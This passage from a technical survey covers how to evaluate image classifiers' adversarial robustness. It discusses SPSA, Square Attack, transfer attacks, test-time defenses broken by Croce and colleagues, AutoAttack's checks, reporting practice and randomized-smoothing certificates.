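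They also ran SPSA on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network as a control. The network kept 51% accuracy under SPSA, compared with 47% under PGD, and SPSA succeeded where PGD had failed on only 0.2% of images. A tester should expect this result when the gradients are sound. *Towards Robust Image Classification Using Sequential Attention Models* (2019) also uses SPSA to check whether a model's apparent robustness comes from gradient obfuscation.

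### Square Attack

Square Attack, which Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Square Attack*, does not estimate a gradient at all. Under an $\ell_\infty$ budget, it works as follows:

1. Add vertical stripes one pixel wide, with each color value in a stripe shifted by $+\epsilon$ or $-\epsilon$ at random.
2. Choose a square at a random position. For each color channel, set the perturbation in the whole square to $+\epsilon$ or $-\epsilon$.
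3. Run the model and compute the correct class's score minus the highest other score.
4. Keep the change if this difference is the lowest so far. Otherwise undo it, and return to step 2.

The squares shrink on a fixed schedule. With the usual settings and 10,000 queries, the first squares on a CIFAR-10 image are 7 pixels wide, and from iteration 2,000 the attack changes one pixel at a time. Squares work well against convolutional networks because the networks' filters add up values from small neighborhoods, and a square covers more complete filter positions than other shapes of the same area. In a test on ImageNet, the attack needed an average of 401 queries to fool a network when it changed scattered pixels with independent signs, and 73 when it changed squares with one sign per channel.

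Square Attack can work well where PGD fails. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested a digit classifier that Mądry and colleagues had trained against $\ell_\infty$ perturbations, but they attacked it with $\ell_2$ perturbations of size up to 2.5. PGD reduced accuracy to 69.2% with one starting point and to 36.0% with 100. A single run of Square Attack reduced it to 2.4%.

Long loops still make the search expensive. At PixelDefend's speed, 10,000 queries take about 46 minutes per image, or a month for 1,000 images. The number of queries may also have to grow. Andriushchenko and colleagues prove that a variant of their attack converges on a smooth loss with no perturbation limit. For squares of width $h$ and $d$ input values, their bound implies that the number of iterations needed to guarantee a gradient below a given size is proportional to

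$$\frac{K d^2}{h^2},$$

where $K$ is the fastest rate at which the gradient can change. This is a worst case, but it indicates how an unstable loop can hurt a search that uses no gradients. Over the range from 0 to 1, each further application of the logistic map multiplies $K$ by about 16, and the guaranteed number of iterations grows by the same factor.

Randomness causes a different problem, because Square Attack compares each new loss with the lowest it has recorded. After 1,000 queries with Gaussian noise, that lowest value is typically about 3.2 standard deviations below the true loss. A change that lowers the true loss by one standard deviation then registers as an improvement only about 1% of the time. Averaging each query over 100 draws would make the noise ten times smaller but the attack 100 times slower.

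### Transfer from a model without the loop

The tester can leave the loop out of the attack by attacking the classifier alone, then passing the finished images through the whole defense. This runs the loop only once per image, or several times if the defense is randomized.

A transfer attack fails when the loop changes which perturbations work. Uesato and colleagues tested an image denoiser that had won a competition on adversarial defenses. Perturbations made for the classifier alone left the defended model with 75% accuracy on ImageNet, but PGD through the denoiser and classifier together reduced accuracy to 0%. High accuracy under transfer may therefore only mean that the two models have different weak points, although low accuracy does demonstrate weakness.

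The choice of which images to transfer also matters. AutoAttack returns the original image if it finds no adversarial example or if the classifier was wrong from the start, so when the classifier is fairly robust, most of the returned images are unmodified. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022) measured the effect on SODEF, the defense with a stabilizing ODE block. SODEF's accuracy was 60.9% on AutoAttack's transferred output, but 52.2% when the transferred images were those with the highest loss, whether or not they had fooled the classifier.

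Attacks usually work better when the stand-in is closer to the real defense. Hedge Defense, which they also studied, alters each input in 20 optimization steps before classifying it. The defense kept 65.9% accuracy on images made to attack the classifier alone, and 61.1% on images made to attack a five-step version of the defense.

### Nine defenses that optimize at test time

Croce and colleagues examined nine recent defenses, including SODEF and Hedge Defense. All nine run an iterative computation on each test input, either to clean the image or to adjust the model. The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget of 8/255 (2/255 for closed-loop control). The last column gives the same classifier's robust accuracy without the defense, and "time" compares the defense's prediction time with that classifier's.

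| Defense | Most effective attack reported | Time | Claimed | Measured | Classifier alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SODEF | Transfer | 2× | 57.76% | 52.2% | 53.9% |
| Hedge Defense | Transfer, BPDA and EOT | 46× | 65.70% | 61.0% | 63.0% |
| Anti-adversary | Transfer | 8× | 79.2% | 63.7% | 63.7% |
| AID-purifier | BPDA | 40× | 52.65% | 43.8% | 49.3% |
| Natural supervision | BPDA and EOT | 407× | 63.83% | 58.4% | 59.4% |
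| ATLD+ | Full gradient | 4× | 65.07% | 12.6% | 7.7% |
| SOAP | BPDA along the trajectory | 518× | 51.02% | 3.7% | 0.0% |
| Closed-loop control | BPDA | 59× | 34.5% | 5.6% | 0.0% |
| ADP | Full gradient and EOT | 176× | 69.71% | 33.7% | 0.0% |

The attacks combine known techniques, but the best combination differs between defenses. ADP's designers had used BPDA with the identity, although the purifier consists only of ordinary network passes. Croce and colleagues backpropagated through all ten of the purifier's updates and averaged 200 random draws, which lowered accuracy to 33.7% in ten attack steps. Lee and Kim later measured 33.48% with their own attack and 66.91% with BPDA. For ATLD+, the only code change was to let gradients flow through the purification step.

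SOAP needed a different approximation. It purifies an image with five steps at each of eleven strengths, then chooses the result with the lowest auxiliary loss. Croce and colleagues averaged the classifier's gradients at the intermediate and final images, so that the attack pushed all of them toward misclassification. After 1,000 iterations, accuracy was 3.7%.

Closed-loop control is a defense that adds corrections to a network's activations and optimizes them for each input. Its designers argued that differentiating through this optimization was too difficult. Croce and colleagues ran the defense to compute the corrections, held them fixed, and differentiated only the final forward pass. The claimed figure in the table comes from Croce and colleagues' reproduction of the original test, in which the designers had reported 50%.

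The anti-adversary defense shows how a gradient-free attack can also fail. The defense changes the image to make the classifier more confident in its first prediction. This almost never changes the label, so it cannot make the classifier much more robust, but it flattens the scores that both PGD and Square Attack rely on. RayS, an attack that uses only predicted labels, left 66.6% accuracy both with and without the defense. A transfer attack lowered accuracy to 63.7% in both cases.

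None of the five defenses built on an adversarially trained classifier improved on it, and Croce and colleagues conclude that four made it weaker. The evidence is clear only for AID-purifier, because the other three gaps are between one and two points on 1,000 images. A loop can still help a weak classifier. On photographs of house numbers, AID-purifier raised robust accuracy from 10.5% to 25.0% under the strongest attack, though ordinary adversarial training gives more than 40% with no extra computation per prediction.

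Croce and colleagues recommend starting with attacks transferred from the classifier alone, then using Square Attack and RayS to check whether the defense improves on that classifier. The tester should next attack the full defense with several losses and restarts. If the defense's gradients fail, they suggest trying more than one BPDA approximation. For randomized defenses, the tester can use EOT or fix the random seed. Fixing the seed also shows how much the randomness contributes, and for the natural supervision defense it lowered accuracy from 58.4% to 56.4%.

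### AutoAttack's warnings

AutoAttack's standard version is designed for deterministic models that do not optimize at test time. In September 2021, its developers added automatic checks for cases where that version might be unsuitable, according to a copy of the documentation on Ecosyste.ms. A copy of the code on Hugging Face checks for randomness, an unusual range of outputs, and computation that changes at test time. It skips the randomness check if the user has chosen the version for randomized defenses.

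These checks produce warnings but don't stop the attack, so a paper can report a normal-looking score for a model that AutoAttack was not built to test. AutoAttack's version for randomized defenses only partly solves this, because it contains only gradient-based attacks. RobustBench, a public ranking based on AutoAttack, excludes models with zero gradients, randomness or test-time optimization. These exclusions make its scores easier to compare, but they also rule out most of the long computations that mask gradients.

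Researchers still regularly use AutoAttack on ordinary classifiers. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) runs it at several budgets on 1,024 images and cites its fixed settings, convergence checks and variety of attacks. *Less is more* notes that researchers had not studied in detail how much its ensemble, random starts and EOT each contribute. Reporting each component's result separately would help, particularly if one causes most of the drop in accuracy.

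### What a report should contain

Carlini and colleagues published a checklist of common evaluation mistakes, but describe its items as "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a complete evaluation. A paper can tick every item and still have an ineffective defense. A later revision of *Learning to Defend by Learning to Attack* (2018) goes through the list item by item. Its entry for the threat model gives neither the attacker's goal nor the budget. Instead, it states that the defense has no masked gradients, which an evaluation has to establish.

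Even an evaluation that uses adaptive attacks can overestimate a defense's robustness. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen defenses whose designers had tried to attack them adaptively. No single strategy would have worked on all thirteen, and they conclude that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. Researchers have since tried to automate them with language models. *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses* publishes logs of attempts by models from 2024 and early 2025.

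For a long computation, a useful report gives at least the following:

- **Best attack per input.** An image counts as robust only if it survives every attack. The report also gives each attack's separate score and, for a randomized defense, the scoring rule.
- **Convergence curves.** These plot loss and accuracy against the number of iterations, random draws and restarts. A flat curve is not enough, because Croce and Hein found that PGD with a fixed step often levels off at a poor solution. The tester should also vary the step size and the length of the backward pass.
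- **Compute.** This includes forward and backward passes per image, the number of images, and the cost of a prediction. With 100 images, a score near 50% has a standard error of five points.
- **The classifier without the loop.** AID-purifier's 43.8% could pass for a modest success if readers did not know that its classifier scored 49.3% alone.
- **Code, weights and settings.** Croce and colleagues had to write Hedge Defense themselves because its code was unavailable, and they had to guess undocumented settings for closed-loop control. Publishing the adversarial images as well lets others check each success without repeating the search.

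### Certified bounds

A certificate is a proof that no perturbation within a given budget changes the model's prediction on a particular input. The share of inputs with a correct, certified prediction is a lower bound on robust accuracy. Many certification methods calculate the range of states that each step could produce, but these estimates become too loose over a long chain. If a method overestimates the range by 5% at each of 200 steps, the final range is about 17,000 times too wide.

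Randomized smoothing avoids this by treating the model as a black box. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to many copies of the input, classifies each copy, and takes a vote. If the winning class has a probability of at least $p > 1/2$ on a noisy copy, no perturbation with an $\ell_2$ length below

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can change the winner, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. The proof holds however long the model's computation is and whatever its gradients look like.

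With $\sigma = 0.25$ and $p = 0.99$, the certified radius is 0.58. But changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives an $\ell_2$ length of 1.74, so the certificate covers every $\ell_\infty$ perturbation only up to about 2.7/255. The tester also has to estimate $p$ by sampling, and even if all 100,000 noisy copies get the same label, the radius at 99.9% confidence is only about 0.95. More noise would increase this maximum radius but make the images harder to classify.

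Those 100,000 runs would take almost eight hours per image at PixelDefend's speed. The certificate also applies only to the version of the model that votes, which needs far more computation per prediction than a single run. In 2020, Croce and Hein judged that provable defenses, including smoothing, could not yet compete with adversarial training on CIFAR-10 at large perturbation budgets.

A certificate does not cover perturbations beyond its radius. The survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) describes an attack that makes larger changes that people still do not notice. The altered image gets a wrong label and its own certificate, so a system that trusted every certified prediction would accept the mistake.
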